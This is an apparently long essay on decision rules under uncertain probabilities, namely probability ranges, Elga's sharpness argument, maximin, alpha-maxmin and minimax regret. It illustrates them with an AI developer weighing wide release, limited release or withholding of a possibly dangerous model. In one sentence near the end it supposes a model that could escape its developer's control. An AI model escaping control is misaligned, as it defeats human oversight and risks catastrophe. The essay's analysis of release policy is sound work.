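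Evidence from several sources can shrink a range as well. Manski gives an example in which data on three clinicians' patients yield survival probabilities of 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. If all the patients have the same survival probability, it must lie in the overlap, between 50% and 60%. Suppose one team of evaluators puts a model's probability of danger between 0.1% and 3%, and another between 1% and 5%. If both teams are right, the range is 1% to 3%, and limited release is the only option left. If the developer trusts only that at least one team is right, the range is 0.1% to 5%, and all three options remain.

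A range that is too narrow can eliminate the best option. If a developer's range is 0.1% to 0.5%, every test leaves only wide release. If the true probability were 5%, wide release would be worth −405, while withholding would be worth 0. An error in the other direction loses less here. A developer who believed 1% to 3% and chose limited release would lose about 51 units relative to wide release if the true probability were 0.1%. The top of the range therefore deserves more scrutiny than the bottom.

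A range can be too wide to be useful. With a range of 0% to 100%, the decision tests rule out no options, and further evidence cannot narrow the range because updating never changes a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. Philosophers call this belief inertia. A developer who starts with a range of 0.1% to 5% can learn from new evidence. If the model passes a test that a safe model is ten times as likely to pass as a dangerous one, the range falls to about 0.01% to 0.52%, and wide release is the only option left.

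One objection is that the developer has replaced one number it could not defend with two. Whether the range ends at 3.8% or 3.9%, for instance, determines whether withholding is ruled out. Some philosophers reply that the ends can be vague too. A simpler reply is that a range is a weaker claim than any single number inside it, so anyone who doubts the ends has even more reason to doubt the single number.

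### Elga's argument for a single number

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person has a single probability for every claim. He thinks nobody has an acceptable account of how a person with a range of probabilities should act. He accepts that ranges look attractive. In his opening example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and no exact probability seems right for the next object being toothpaste.

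His argument uses two bets on one claim, for example that it will rain tomorrow.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | +15 |
| Bet B | +15 | −10 |

A bookmaker offers a person bet A, which wins 15 if it stays dry and loses 10 if it rains, and then immediately offers bet B, which has the opposite payoffs. She knows in advance that both are coming, cares only about money and learns nothing about the weather in between. Accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. If she has a single probability of rain, she accepts bet A when it is below 60% and bet B when it is above 40%, so she always accepts at least one. If her probability is instead a range from 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A runs from −5 to 12.5 and that of bet B from −7.5 to 10, so neither maximality nor E-admissibility requires her to accept either. She may refuse both and gain nothing, even though she knew beforehand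 that accepting both would pay 5 for certain. Elga says that no perfectly rational person would do this.

The release decision can produce the same pattern. Suppose someone offers the developer a contract that pays 10,050 if the model is dangerous and costs 50 if it is safe. Wide release and the contract together yield 50 in either state. But the expected value of each one alone goes from negative to positive within the probability range of 0.1% to 5%, so the developer may turn down both. The developer may never face such a pair of choices, because no payment could undo an irreversible catastrophe. The example is therefore more relevant to ranges in general than to this release.

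Elga rejects several ways out. One is to bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the range, here 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45, but he says that if the evidence cannot support a precise probability, it cannot support a precise price. Another is to narrow the range after each choice, so that someone who refuses bet A ends up with 60% to 80% and then accepts bet B. But then putting on a raincoat would make a person more confident of rain. A third is to require a person to treat the two choices as parts of one plan. Elga replies that when bet B arrives, someone who has refused bet A faces the same payoffs as someone who never saw it, so if both care only about money, the same choices must be rational for both.

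### Replies to Elga

Some defenders of ranges accept the result. Levi anticipated it and held that a rational person may refuse both bets. Elga finds this implausible and asks readers to imagine someone refusing both, but admits he has no further argument. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people who use ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

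Others look for a better rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chandler (2014), in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, pointed out that one kind of rule for ranges does forbid refusing both bets. This undercuts Elga's claim that no such rule exists, and he acknowledged the point in a correction to his paper. Bradley and Steele object that the rule gives odd advice in other cases. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, offers a different rule that gives the intuitive answer, but also constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder for supporters of ranges to solve.

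Another reply is that a range might accurately describe what a person knows even if no good decision rule for ranges existed. Bradley and Steele add that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that any two goods can be ranked, which seems too strong. This is a fair defence of ranges as a way of describing evidence, but it is less help to a developer who wants to know what to do.

### Averaging over the range

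Even if Elga is right, his argument does not determine which probability the developer should use. He states that several different single probabilities may be reasonable on the same evidence.

A common suggestion is to spread weight evenly over the range and use the average. Only the average matters, because each option's expected value is linear in p, but it depends on which quantity the weight is spread over. A range from 0.1% to 5% is the same as a range from one dangerous model in 1,000 to one in 20. Spreading weight evenly over the numbers from 20 to 1,000 is as natural as spreading it over the percentages, but it gives a different average probability.

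| Weight spread evenly over | Average probability | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| The probability, from 0.1% to 5% | 2.55% | Limited release |
| The logarithm of the probability | 1.25% | Limited release |
| The number of models per dangerous one, from 20 to 1,000 | 0.40% | Wide release |

Climate scientists have the same difficulty with ice in clouds. They can describe the ice by how long it stays in the cloud or by how fast it falls, but spreading probability evenly over one quantity spreads it unevenly over the other. Keeping the whole set of probabilities avoids this difficulty because the set is the same on both scales.

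Dominitz and Manski object more generally that researchers often have little credible basis for choosing a single probability distribution over the possibilities, and that those who choose one anyway claim more certainty than the evidence supports. Someone who favours averaging can answer that a rough distribution is better than none, and that limited release does best on two of the three scales, but the evidence gives the developer no reason to decide by counting scales.

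### Choosing among the options that remain

Manski says that if several options survive the tests, nobody can call any of them optimal, and the decider can only choose by some reasonable criterion. The tests do not rank the survivors, and a small improvement to one rarely changes that. For example, if the benefit of wide release rose from 100 to 110, all three options would still survive over the range 0.1% to 5%. The developer's position therefore differs from a tie, which any small improvement would break.

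Levi did not regard this as a failure, because he thought a rational person may face a choice in which no option is best and may then use other values to decide. Troffaes notes that rules comparing options only by their lowest expected value usually pick a single option, even in complete ignorance, and rules based on regret do much the same.

How much the remaining freedom matters depends on who is choosing. The person who posted a July 2026 summary of Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, had in mind an argument that if ranges are wide, nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action over another. The poster agrees with Elga and so sets the argument aside. A company faces a more ordinary difficulty, because its managers may already want to release the model for commercial reasons, and over the range 0.1% to 5% none of the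 three tests gives them a reason not to. A regulator using the same range and tests would have no objection to the release, or to a competitor withholding its model.

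## Judging options by their worst case (maximin and alpha-maxmin)

Over the range from 0.1% to 5%, the tests that eliminate options don't rule out any of the three. A cautious developer may want to choose by comparing how badly each option could turn out. The statistician Abraham Wald built a general rule on this idea in the 1940s. Economists call it maximin because the decider maximizes the minimum payoff.

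### Worst outcomes and worst averages

In Wald's version, the decider chooses the option whose worst outcome in any state is least bad. Wide release can lose 10,000 and limited release can lose 1,000, while withholding is worth 0 in both states, so the developer withholds. The rule needs no probabilities and uses only the order of the outcomes, so the developer would still withhold if releasing a dangerous model lost only one unit, or if releasing a safe one gained a million.

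A later version uses a range of probabilities. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper published in a journal in 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler start from Ellsberg's urns. They suggest that a person who knows too little about an urn to settle on one probability considers a set of them, and values each bet by its lowest expected value over the set. In the release example these are the lower expected values of −405, −12 and 0, so the developer again withholds, but withholding now beats limited release by only 12 units.

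Wald's version is the special case in which the set contains every probability from 0% to 100%. A narrower set can change the choice. If the range stops at 3%, limited release is worth at least 8.8 and the developer picks it. If it stops at 0.5%, wide release is worth at least 49.5 and limited release at least 34.8, so the developer picks wide release. Both kinds of release do worst at the top of the range, so in this example the developer needs to compute expected values only there.

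Gilboa and Schmeidler obtain the rule by weakening one axiom of expected value theory. The independence axiom requires that someone who prefers option F to option G also prefers a mixture of F with any third option to the same mixture of G with that third option. They require this only if the third option has the same outcome in every state.

The restriction matters because a third option whose payoff varies can act as a hedge. Take the contract described earlier, which pays the developer 10,050 if the model is dangerous and costs 50 if it is safe. A maximin developer prefers withholding to wide release, but mixing each option equally with the contract reverses that preference. The mixture with wide release is worth 25 in either state, while the mixture with withholding could have an expected value as low as −20. Under the full independence axiom this reversal is a mistake, but Gilboa and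 Schmeidler see it as a sensible response to hedging.

They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which someone indifferent between two options finds a mixture of them at least as good as either. For example, a player facing the urn with unknown proportions can toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on, and then has an even chance of winning whatever the urn holds. Together with some standard assumptions, these axioms imply that a person chooses as if maximizing the lowest expected value over some set of probabilities.

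The theorem derives that set from the person's choices and doesn't tie it to evidence, so two developers with identical test results could satisfy every axiom while acting on quite different ranges. The theorem shows that the rule is coherent, which helps rebut the claim that only expected value maximizers are consistent, but the developer still has to defend the 5% figure. The rule also doesn't solve Elga's puzzle, because both of his bets have a negative lowest expected value and a maximin decider refuses each one as it arrives.

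### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known case against maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). He was replying to the philosopher John Rawls, who had argued that people would use maximin to choose the basic rules of their society if they didn't know their own place in it.

Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires her to fly there the next day. The worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, and the worst outcome of staying is a poor job. Under maximin she has to stay, however unlikely the crash and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, she could never cross a street or drive over a bridge. Harsanyi objects that the rule makes behaviour depend entirely on an unlikely misfortune.

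This objection seems decisive against Wald's version as a general rule. A developer who followed it strictly would have to withhold a spell checker if someone could describe a way for it to do harm. The objection is less damaging to the version that uses a range of probabilities. If the New Yorker is sure that the probability of a crash is at most one in a million, she evaluates the flight at that probability and presumably goes. A developer whose range also stopped at one in a million would value wide release at no less than 99.99 and would release.

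But the top of the range still has too much influence, and one pessimistic evaluator could in effect decide the matter by setting it. With a range of 0.1% to 5%, a maximin developer would accept wide release only if its value when the model is safe rose from 100 to more than 526. Moving the top from 3.8% to 3.9% changes the choice from limited release to withholding, even if every evaluator agrees that the lower figures are more credible.

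Harsanyi goes further and claims that maximin gives reasonable advice only where it roughly agrees with expected value. His everyday examples don't quite establish this. People know from long records that plane, car and bridge accidents are unlikely, so the examples mainly show that maximin is a bad rule when the probabilities are known to be small. Harsanyi would not accept a distinction between known and unknown probabilities, because he believed that a rational person always has a probability to use.

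### Rawls's three conditions

Rawls did not recommend maximin for everyday life either. He called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, sets out the three features that Rawls thought made it reasonable:

- **Unknown probabilities.** The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely uncertain of them.
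- **Little interest in further gains.** The chooser "cares very little, if anything, for what he might gain" above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- **Unacceptable outcomes.** The rejected options could end in a way that the chooser can hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions hold to a high degree. The New Yorker's choice does not meet the first two, because she knows that crashes are rare and she wants the better job.

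The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to precaution in 2006. In his example, one option ends with either $100 or being shot, and the other ends with either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the bad endings are, and the extra $50 matters little, it looks foolhardy to risk being shot. Gardiner concludes that when Rawls's conditions hold, governments should act to avoid the worst case. He argues that climate change qualifies because nobody has reliable probabilities for its costs, which could be catastrophic, and the world economy can manage the expense of cutting emissions.

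Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, which rules out the invented story about the spelling checker. Hopster, another philosopher who defends a version of the precautionary principle, reports that everyone writing on it seems to agree. But as Sunstein notices, calling a threat unrealistic is a claim about its probability, which is supposed to be unknown. Both requirements can be met if the decider knows enough to say that the probability is more than trivial but not enough to say what it is, as with a range such as 0.1% to 5%.

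The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Maximin* (2020), considers maximin generally a bad rule for regulators because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he names four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is fairly probable or so bad that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies removing it, which is close to Harsanyi's view. The other two are Knightian uncertainty and "fat tails", where extreme outcomes are more probable than usual.

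Sunstein's main objection is that Rawls's conditions make the argument for maximin nearly trivial. People should obviously pay a dollar to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe, but real disputes arise when the precaution is expensive. He imagines a society facing ten, twenty or a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, each expensive to eliminate. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on the first few and have nothing left for very bad hazards with a 90% chance of happening.

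He rejects a more common complaint, that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion, because it presupposes probabilities and there are none under pure Knightian uncertainty. He concedes that the complaint has force under what he calls bounded uncertainty, for instance when regulators know that the probability of a terrible outcome lies between 0.02% and 0.05%.

### Whether an AI release meets the conditions

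The experts are so far apart that the developer's ignorance of p comes close to Rawls's description. Savage's followers would object that the developer's choice reveals a probability. Sunstein answers that someone could also infer probabilities about cars and strange noises from the choices of his two Labradors, but it does not follow that the dogs know the odds. However, the developer has a range for p, 0.1% to 5%, so the uncertainty is bounded, as Sunstein thinks it is in most regulatory problems. This favours the range-based version of maximin over Wald's.

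The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Sunstein says that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A company that has spent heavily on training a model cares about selling it, and patients who might benefit from better drug research care about the model's release too. The condition is easier to meet when the choice is about timing. Suppose six more months of testing would reveal any danger and would reduce the value of a safe model from 100 to 95. Few people would risk losing 10,000 units to gain 5 more. This depends on tests good enough to find the danger. A developer without them would have to give up much more than 5 units to avoid the worst case.

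A loss of 10,000 is unacceptable by the design of the example, as a real catastrophe would be. It is less clear whether the loss of 1,000 from limited release is also unacceptable. The argument also assumes that the cautious option has no unacceptable outcome. Critics who say caution creates catastrophes dispute this. If a competitor would release an equally dangerous model anyway, withholding might also lead to a loss of 10,000, in which case Wald's rule would no longer favour withholding over wide release.

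The conditions therefore support moving from wide to limited release better than they support moving from limited release to withholding. In the first step, the developer gives up at most 51 units of expected value, at the bottom of the range, and avoids losing 393 at the top. In the second, the developer gives up as much as 39 and avoids losing at most 12. Caring little about 51 units when 393 are at stake is a recognisable attitude to risk, but it is much harder to explain caring little about 39 when only 12 are at stake. Rawls's defence gives a good reason not to release widely, but only a weak one for withholding, which maximin requires.

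Sunstein uses a similar test, asking how much worse the worst case is and how much the decider loses by avoiding it. He thinks regulators can often answer both questions without probabilities. In his example, one option yields between −5 and 10 and another between −6 and 15. If the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, maximin is attractive, but if it hardly matters, the decider should choose the second option for its chance of 15.

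A comparison of this kind implicitly contains a probability. Given what wide release gains and loses relative to limited release, the two options break even when the probability of catastrophe is 0.66%. If nobody could seriously defend a probability that low, the sizes of the gains and losses would be enough to decide between them. In the example, the range of probabilities starts at 0.1%, so the sizes alone are not enough.

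### Losses without a clear ceiling

A decider who reasons from the worst case has to know how bad it could be. The figure of −10,000 limits the loss, but for some catastrophes nobody knows the limit. Weitzman (2009) examines this problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. Economists have to estimate basic features of the climate and the economy from limited data, and the uncertainty that remains after they have learned what they can from the evidence makes extreme outcomes more probable in their forecasts.

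Suppose a loss of 10,000 has a probability of 1%, and each tenfold larger loss is a fifth as likely. These losses add 100, 200, 400 and so on to the expected loss, which grows without limit. If each tenfold larger loss is instead a twentieth as likely, they add 100, 50, 25 and so on, for a total of 200. But if, with these same probabilities, people are so averse to risk that they regard each tenfold larger loss as thirty times as bad, the terms become 100, 150, 225 and so on, and the sum again grows without limit.

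Weitzman's "dismal theorem", as Nordhaus (2010) summarises it, is that expected utility does not exist under certain circumstances, so standard analysis cannot be applied. Those circumstances are fat tails combined with strong risk aversion, and the theorem does not cover situations without them. Weitzman puts the burden of proof in climate policy on those who use the standard calculation, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on those who want to restrict AI.

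Nobody has data from which to estimate how quickly the probability of an AI loss falls as its size grows, so a developer cannot tell which of the three sums applies. Maximin doesn't use probabilities, but it helps only when the possible loss from at least one option is bounded. If wide release could cause a loss of any size and withholding is worth 0, the developer withholds without needing to know the size. But if limited release could also cause a loss of any size, maximin cannot rank it against wide release, even though limited release exposes far fewer people. Thieves could also steal a withheld model and cause the same losses, in which case maximin doesn't favour any option.

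Gardiner proposes excluding cases that are too far-fetched so that the decider can again reach an answer, but the answer then depends on which cases are excluded. Two officials with the same evidence could disagree about whether the worst realistic outcome is a loss of 10,000 or 1,000,000, and they would have no agreed way to settle the difference.

### Mixing the worst case with the best

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested scoring each option by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes. The weight on the worst outcome, alpha, ranges from 0 to 1. An alpha of 1 gives Wald's maximin, and an alpha of 0 gives maximax, which scores options only by their best case.

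Hurwicz's rule, applied directly to the outcomes in the example, gives wide release a score of 100 − 10,100 × alpha and limited release a score of 40 − 1,040 × alpha. These are the expected-value formulas with alpha in place of p. The developer releases widely only if alpha is below 0.0066 and withholds if it is above 0.0385. Even a developer who put 95% of the weight on the best case (alpha = 0.05) would therefore withhold.

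Later economists applied the same idea to a set of probabilities, as Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, recount. The result is alpha-maxmin, which scores an option as

alpha × lowest expected value + (1 − alpha) × highest expected value.

*Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) confirms that an alpha of 1 gives Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. With the range from 0.1% to 5%, the scores are:

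- wide release: −405 × alpha + 89.9 × (1 − alpha) = 89.9 − 494.9 × alpha
- limited release: −12 × alpha + 38.96 × (1 − alpha) = 38.96 − 50.96 × alpha
- withholding: 0

Wide and limited release score the same when alpha is 50.94/443.94, or 0.115. Limited release scores 0, the same as withholding, when alpha is 38.96/50.96, or 0.765. The developer releases widely if alpha is below 0.115, chooses limited release between 0.115 and 0.765, and withholds above 0.765.

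| Alpha | Wide release | Limited release | Withholding | Choice | Single probability with the same scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9 | 39.0 | 0 | Wide release | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 40.4 | 33.9 | 0 | Wide release | 0.59% |
| 0.5 | −157.6 | 13.5 | 0 | Limited release | 2.55% |
| 0.8 | −306.0 | −1.8 | 0 | Withholding | 4.02% |
| 1 | −405 | −12 | 0 | Withholding | 5% |

As the last column shows, each alpha corresponds to a probability in the range. An alpha of 0.5 gives the same scores as a probability of 2.55%, the ordinary midpoint. In this example, choosing an alpha is the same as choosing a single probability, even though the developer could not defend any one value.

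The equivalence fails when options do badly at opposite ends of the probability range. The contract that pays if the model is dangerous has its lowest expected value, −39.9, when p is 0.1% and its highest, 455, when p is 5%. With an alpha of 0.1, the developer values the contract at 405.5 and wide release at 40.4, though the two together are worth exactly 50. The developer treats danger as likely when valuing the contract and as unlikely when valuing the release. This makes the value of a package depend on how it is divided, though defenders can call it optimism about each option taken alone.

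Bardier and colleagues compare some options without using the weight. Under their rule, one option is better than another only if its worst case and its best case are both better. If the catastrophe probability ranges from 0.1% to 5%, the rule ranks none of the developer's options, because any option with a better best case than another also has a worse worst case. If the range is 0.7% to 3%, the rule ranks limited release first, because its worst and best cases are both better than those of either alternative. Bardier and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a person who extends such a partial ranking to every pair of options will be using alpha-maxmin with one fixed alpha.

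### Farber's proposal for regulators

The law professor Daniel Farber has argued for a decade that governments should use alpha-maxmin. In *Uncertainty* (2012, abridged from a 2011 article), he criticizes officials for tending to leave out what they cannot quantify. His example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear plants in its environmental statements because it could not quantify the risk. The Regulatory Review's *The “α-Precautionary Principle”* (2012) places his proposal between conventional risk assessment and the precautionary principle.

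Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, returns to the subject and names runaway AI among the risks that nobody can quantify. He criticises the guidance that the White House budget office gave to agencies in 2003. It told them to present several scenarios when they could not estimate probabilities, but not how to construct the scenarios or what to do with the results. Farber would have officials answer three questions:

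1. What is the best outcome plausible enough to be worth considering?
2. What is the worst outcome worth considering?
3. How optimistic or pessimistic should we be in balancing the two?

He illustrates the method with two models of the same decision, one predicting an expected harm of $1 billion and the other $10 billion. Nobody knows how likely each model is to be right. With an alpha of 0.7, and ignoring risk aversion within each model, the official would act as if the expected harm were $7.3 billion.

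Farber calls maximin a "blunt tool", especially where precaution is expensive. He prefers alpha-maxmin because it accounts for the benefits officials would forgo and requires only simple arithmetic. Rival methods need more information, such as the likelihood of each probability distribution or a middle estimate in addition to the two extremes. He argues hardest on democratic grounds, since experts normally bury value judgements inside technical analysis, while the third question puts the main one to elected or appointed officials, where legislators and journalists can see it. In *Comment on "Uncertainty"*, Woo, a specialist in catastrophe modelling, agrees that making the lost benefit explicit and measurable has practical merit. In the example, a developer who withheld the model would have to admit to forgoing up to 39 units to avoid losing 12.

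Farber also defends the pessimism. In a laboratory, a person who avoids the unknown urn may be making an error, because she knows that it contains only two colours. Outside the laboratory, if two models of a situation give very different answers, probably nobody understands the situation and the truth may lie outside both, so it is reasonable to want to avoid it. But he says that decision science has no consensus on uncertain catastrophes and that no method has emerged as the best for every situation.

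### Nothing fixes alpha

Evidence could show that a developer's range is wrong, but it is hard to see what evidence could show that an alpha of 0.1 is wrong and 0.5 is right. Bardier and colleagues prove that alpha is unique, so an observer could work it out from a person's choices, but the proof gives no reason to approve of those choices. Studying how people behave would not settle which alpha is right either. Bardier and colleagues describe models for people who avoid ambiguity when an event is moderately likely and seek it when the event is unlikely, so an alpha measured on everyday bets may not carry over to rare catastrophes.

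Alpha also has no fixed meaning. The economist Nicholas Stern, whom Farber quotes, says that the weight on the worst outcome reflects pessimism, concern about the size of the threat, and possibly a hunch about which probabilities are more plausible. The hunch is a belief about the world, but Farber's third question presents all three as an attitude. The same alpha can lead to different decisions depending on how officials answer the first two questions. An alpha of 0.5 leads to withholding if they take the best and worst outcomes to be +100 and −10,000, but to limited release if they use the highest and lowest expected values over the range instead.

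The best reply is that officials may not need to agree on alpha. Limited release ranks first for every alpha from 0.115 to 0.765, so officials with quite different levels of pessimism could agree on it. This is an advantage over choosing a probability by an arbitrary formula, because everyone can see how much they can disagree about alpha without changing the decision. But these limits depend on the other inputs. If both harms were twice as large, limited release would rank first only from 0.047 to 0.380, and a moderately pessimistic official would withhold. A company that wants to release could also pick its alpha after seeing which values allow it. Publishing alpha before the tests would prevent that, but the company could still adjust the range.

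It is debatable whether caution should depend on not knowing the probabilities. Suppose evaluators established that p is exactly 0.5%. The lowest and highest expected values would coincide, alpha would make no difference, and the developer would release widely. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes ambiguity aversion, which is caution about unknown probabilities, from risk avoidance, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. It argues that risk avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. A risk-avoiding developer who doubled the probability of catastrophe in her calculations would value wide release at −1 and limited release at 29.6, so she would still restrict access. She would have to justify the doubling, just as Farber's officials have to justify their alpha, but learning the exact probability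 would not by itself make her less cautious.

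## Judging options by their largest regret (minimax regret)

A developer who follows maximin withholds the model without considering the benefit users lose if it was safe. In a 1951 essay on Wald's work, Leonard Savage proposed a rule that counts this loss. Three years later, he argued that a rational person acts as if she had a probability for every state.

### Regret and Savage's rule

Regret, in the technical sense, is the difference between an option's outcome in a given state of the world and the best outcome any option would have produced in that state. Savage's minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. In its simplest form, the rule uses only the outcomes, not probabilities.

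| | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide release | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Limited release | 60 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Withholding | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The developer withholds, as under Wald's maximin, but here the size of the benefit matters. If wide release of a safe model were worth a million, withholding would have a regret of a million and the developer would release widely, whereas under Wald's rule they would still withhold. Harsanyi's objection still applies to the simple form of minimax regret. His New Yorker would regret a fatal flight more than a poor job, so she would still turn down Chicago however safe the flight was.

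A less extreme version of the rule uses a range of probabilities. It treats each probability in the range as a state, and an option's regret at that probability is the highest expected value available there minus the option's expected value.

| Probability of danger | Wide release | Limited release | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 50.9 | 89.9 |
| 1% | 30.6 | 0 | 29.6 |
| 3% | 211.8 | 0 | 8.8 |
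| 5% | 405 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 405 | 50.9 | 89.9 |

The developer chooses limited release. Its largest regret, 50.9, arises if the probability is 0.1% and wide release would have been better.

An option's largest regret always occurs at one end of the range of p. Each option's expected value is a straight line when plotted against p, and the best available value follows the highest of the three lines, so its slope increases from −10,100 to −1,040 to 0 as p rises. An option's regret is the best available value minus that option's expected value. Subtracting a straight line from a curve whose slope only increases leaves a curve that can dip in the middle but can't peak there. The same holds for any number of options, as long as the choice doesn't affect p.

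Because minimax regret takes both ends of the probability range into account, the choice is less sensitive to the top of the range than it is under maximin. With the bottom fixed at 0.1%, limited release minimizes the largest regret for any top between 1.2% and 12.5%. A maximin developer switches from limited release to withholding once the top passes 3.85%. Benefits also carry more weight under minimax regret. The developer would move to wide release if the value of wide release when the model is safe rose from 100 to about 282, whereas a maximin developer would need more than 526.

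The table compares the developer with someone who knows p exactly, and the results depend on that benchmark. A stricter benchmark is someone who knows whether the model is dangerous. Against this benchmark, expected regret is 10,000p for wide release, 60 + 940p for limited release and 100 − 100p for withholding. The largest values over the range of p are 500, 107 and 99.9, so minimax regret narrowly favors withholding. For a patient, p can be the share of similar patients who turn out to be ill, but it is harder to say what knowing p exactly would mean for one new model. The remaining calculations here use the known-p benchmark, as Manski does for medical treatment.

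Manski describes the rule as minimizing the "maximum distance from optimality", and his case for it begins with a criticism of statistical tests. Medical trials usually allow a 5% chance of adopting a new treatment that is no better than the old one, and a 10% to 20% chance of missing one that is better. He and Aleksey Tetenov objected that nothing in the theory justifies these figures, and that they ignore how much patients lose from each mistake. Regret combines the probability of a mistake with the size of the loss. The trial convention would serve an AI developer badly. Suppose its tests had a 5% chance of holding back a safe model and a 20% chance of clearing a dangerous one. If the only options were wide release and withholding, the average loss would be 5 units if the model is safe and 2,000 if it is dangerous.

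### When the only choice is to release or withhold

Suppose the developer cannot restrict access. The expected value of wide release is 10,100 × (0.99% − p), where p is the probability of catastrophe and 0.99% is the break-even probability, at which releasing and withholding have the same expected value. Let p range from a to b, with the break-even probability between them.

- Wide release has its largest regret at the top: 10,100 × (b − 0.99%).
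- Withholding has its largest regret at the bottom: 10,100 × (0.99% − a).

Wide release has the smaller maximum regret when b − 0.99% is less than 0.99% − a, which means (a + b)/2 is below 0.99%. Minimax regret therefore compares the midpoint of the range with the break-even probability. Maximin and alpha-maxmin each compare a different point in the range with that probability.

| Rule | Point compared with 0.99% | Its value for 0.1% to 5% | Choice |
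|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Top of the range | 5% | Withholding |
| Minimax regret | Midpoint | 2.55% | Withholding |
| Alpha-maxmin | alpha × top + (1 − alpha) × bottom | 0.59% if alpha is 0.1 | Wide release |

The alpha-maxmin developer releases widely if alpha is below 0.182. With two options, minimax regret gives the same choice as an alpha of one half, so a developer who uses it doesn't have to defend a value of alpha. Maximin and minimax regret disagree if the catastrophe probability ranges from 0.1% to 1.5%. Minimax regret favours wide release because the midpoint, 0.8%, is below the break-even probability of 0.99%. The largest regret is 51.5 units for wide release and 89.9 for withholding. Maximin favours withholding because the upper end of the range, 1.5%, is above 0.99%.

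*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) restates the midpoint result from Manski's 2018 work on medicine. A clinician must choose between watching a patient and treating aggressively, for instance by removing a tumour that may be harmless. Watching is worth 1 if the patient is well and 0 if ill. Surgery removes any disease and has the same side effects either way, so it is worth a fixed amount between 0 and 1. If that amount is 0.7, the break-even probability of illness is 30%. Under minimax regret, a clinician who knows only that the probability is between 10% and 45% watches the patient, because the midpoint, 27.5%, is below 30%. Under maximin the clinician operates. In the release example, wide release corresponds to watching and withholding to surgery.

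Suppose the chance of rain in Elga's two bets ranges from 10% to 80%. The largest regret from refusing bet A is 12.5, and from accepting it, 5. For bet B, the figures are 10 and 7.5. A person who minimizes her largest regret therefore accepts each bet as it is offered and gains 5 for certain, whereas a maximin decider refuses both. But by the midpoint result, she is in effect betting as if the probability of rain were exactly 45%, so Elga's objection to midpoint betting applies to her. He argues that evidence too vague to support a precise probability is also too vague to support precise betting prices.

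A decider can sometimes combine options. Dominitz and Manski mention that a health planner with many similar patients can give each treatment to some of them. If a model's benefits and harms both grew in proportion to its number of users, a developer could minimize its largest regret by releasing the model to about 18% of them. The largest regret would then be 73.6, compared with 89.9 for withholding the model. This approach is reasonable for ordinary misuse, but it doesn't work for a model that might escape its developer's control, because one copy could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

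### How the list of options changes the choice

The midpoint shortcut fails with three options. With all three available and the range widened to 0.1%–10%, withholding has the highest expected value at the midpoint of 5.05%, but minimax regret favours limited release, whose largest regret is 64, against 89.9 for withholding. Removing wide release from the list changes the choice to withholding, even though the developer would not have chosen wide release. The best alternative at 0.1% is then limited release, so the largest regret of withholding drops to 39.0.

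This can also lead a developer to choose a more dangerous option. Suppose the range is again 0.1% to 5% and the developer can at first only release widely or withhold. A third option is then added, which is to publish the model for anyone to download with its safeguards removed. This option is worth +470 if the model is safe, because many more people can build on it, and −49,000 if the model is dangerous.

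| | Expected value at 0.1% | Expected value at 5% | Largest regret without open release | Largest regret with open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide release | 89.9 | −405 | 405 | 405 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 89.9 | 420.5 |
| Open release | 420.5 | −2,003.5 | n/a | 2,003.5 |

Adding open release to the options changes the developer's choice from withholding to wide release, even though the developer has learned nothing new about the model. Open release has by far the largest regret, so nobody following the rule would pick it, but including it raises the regret of withholding to 420.5 if the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%. Wide release has the highest expected value only when that probability is between 0.94% and 0.99%.

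A developer who can also restrict access is less exposed to this, but can still be affected. With all four options, limited release still ranks first, with a largest regret of 381.6. If open release of a safe model were worth 500 instead of 470, that regret would rise to 411.5 and the rule would choose wide release, at 405.

Critics regard this as a plain mistake. Whether withholding is better than wide release should depend only on those two options, and somebody who changes her mind because of an option she then rejects seems confused. A manager who wants wide release could also exploit the rule by proposing an extravagant option that the board is sure to reject, because its presence would still change the board's choice.

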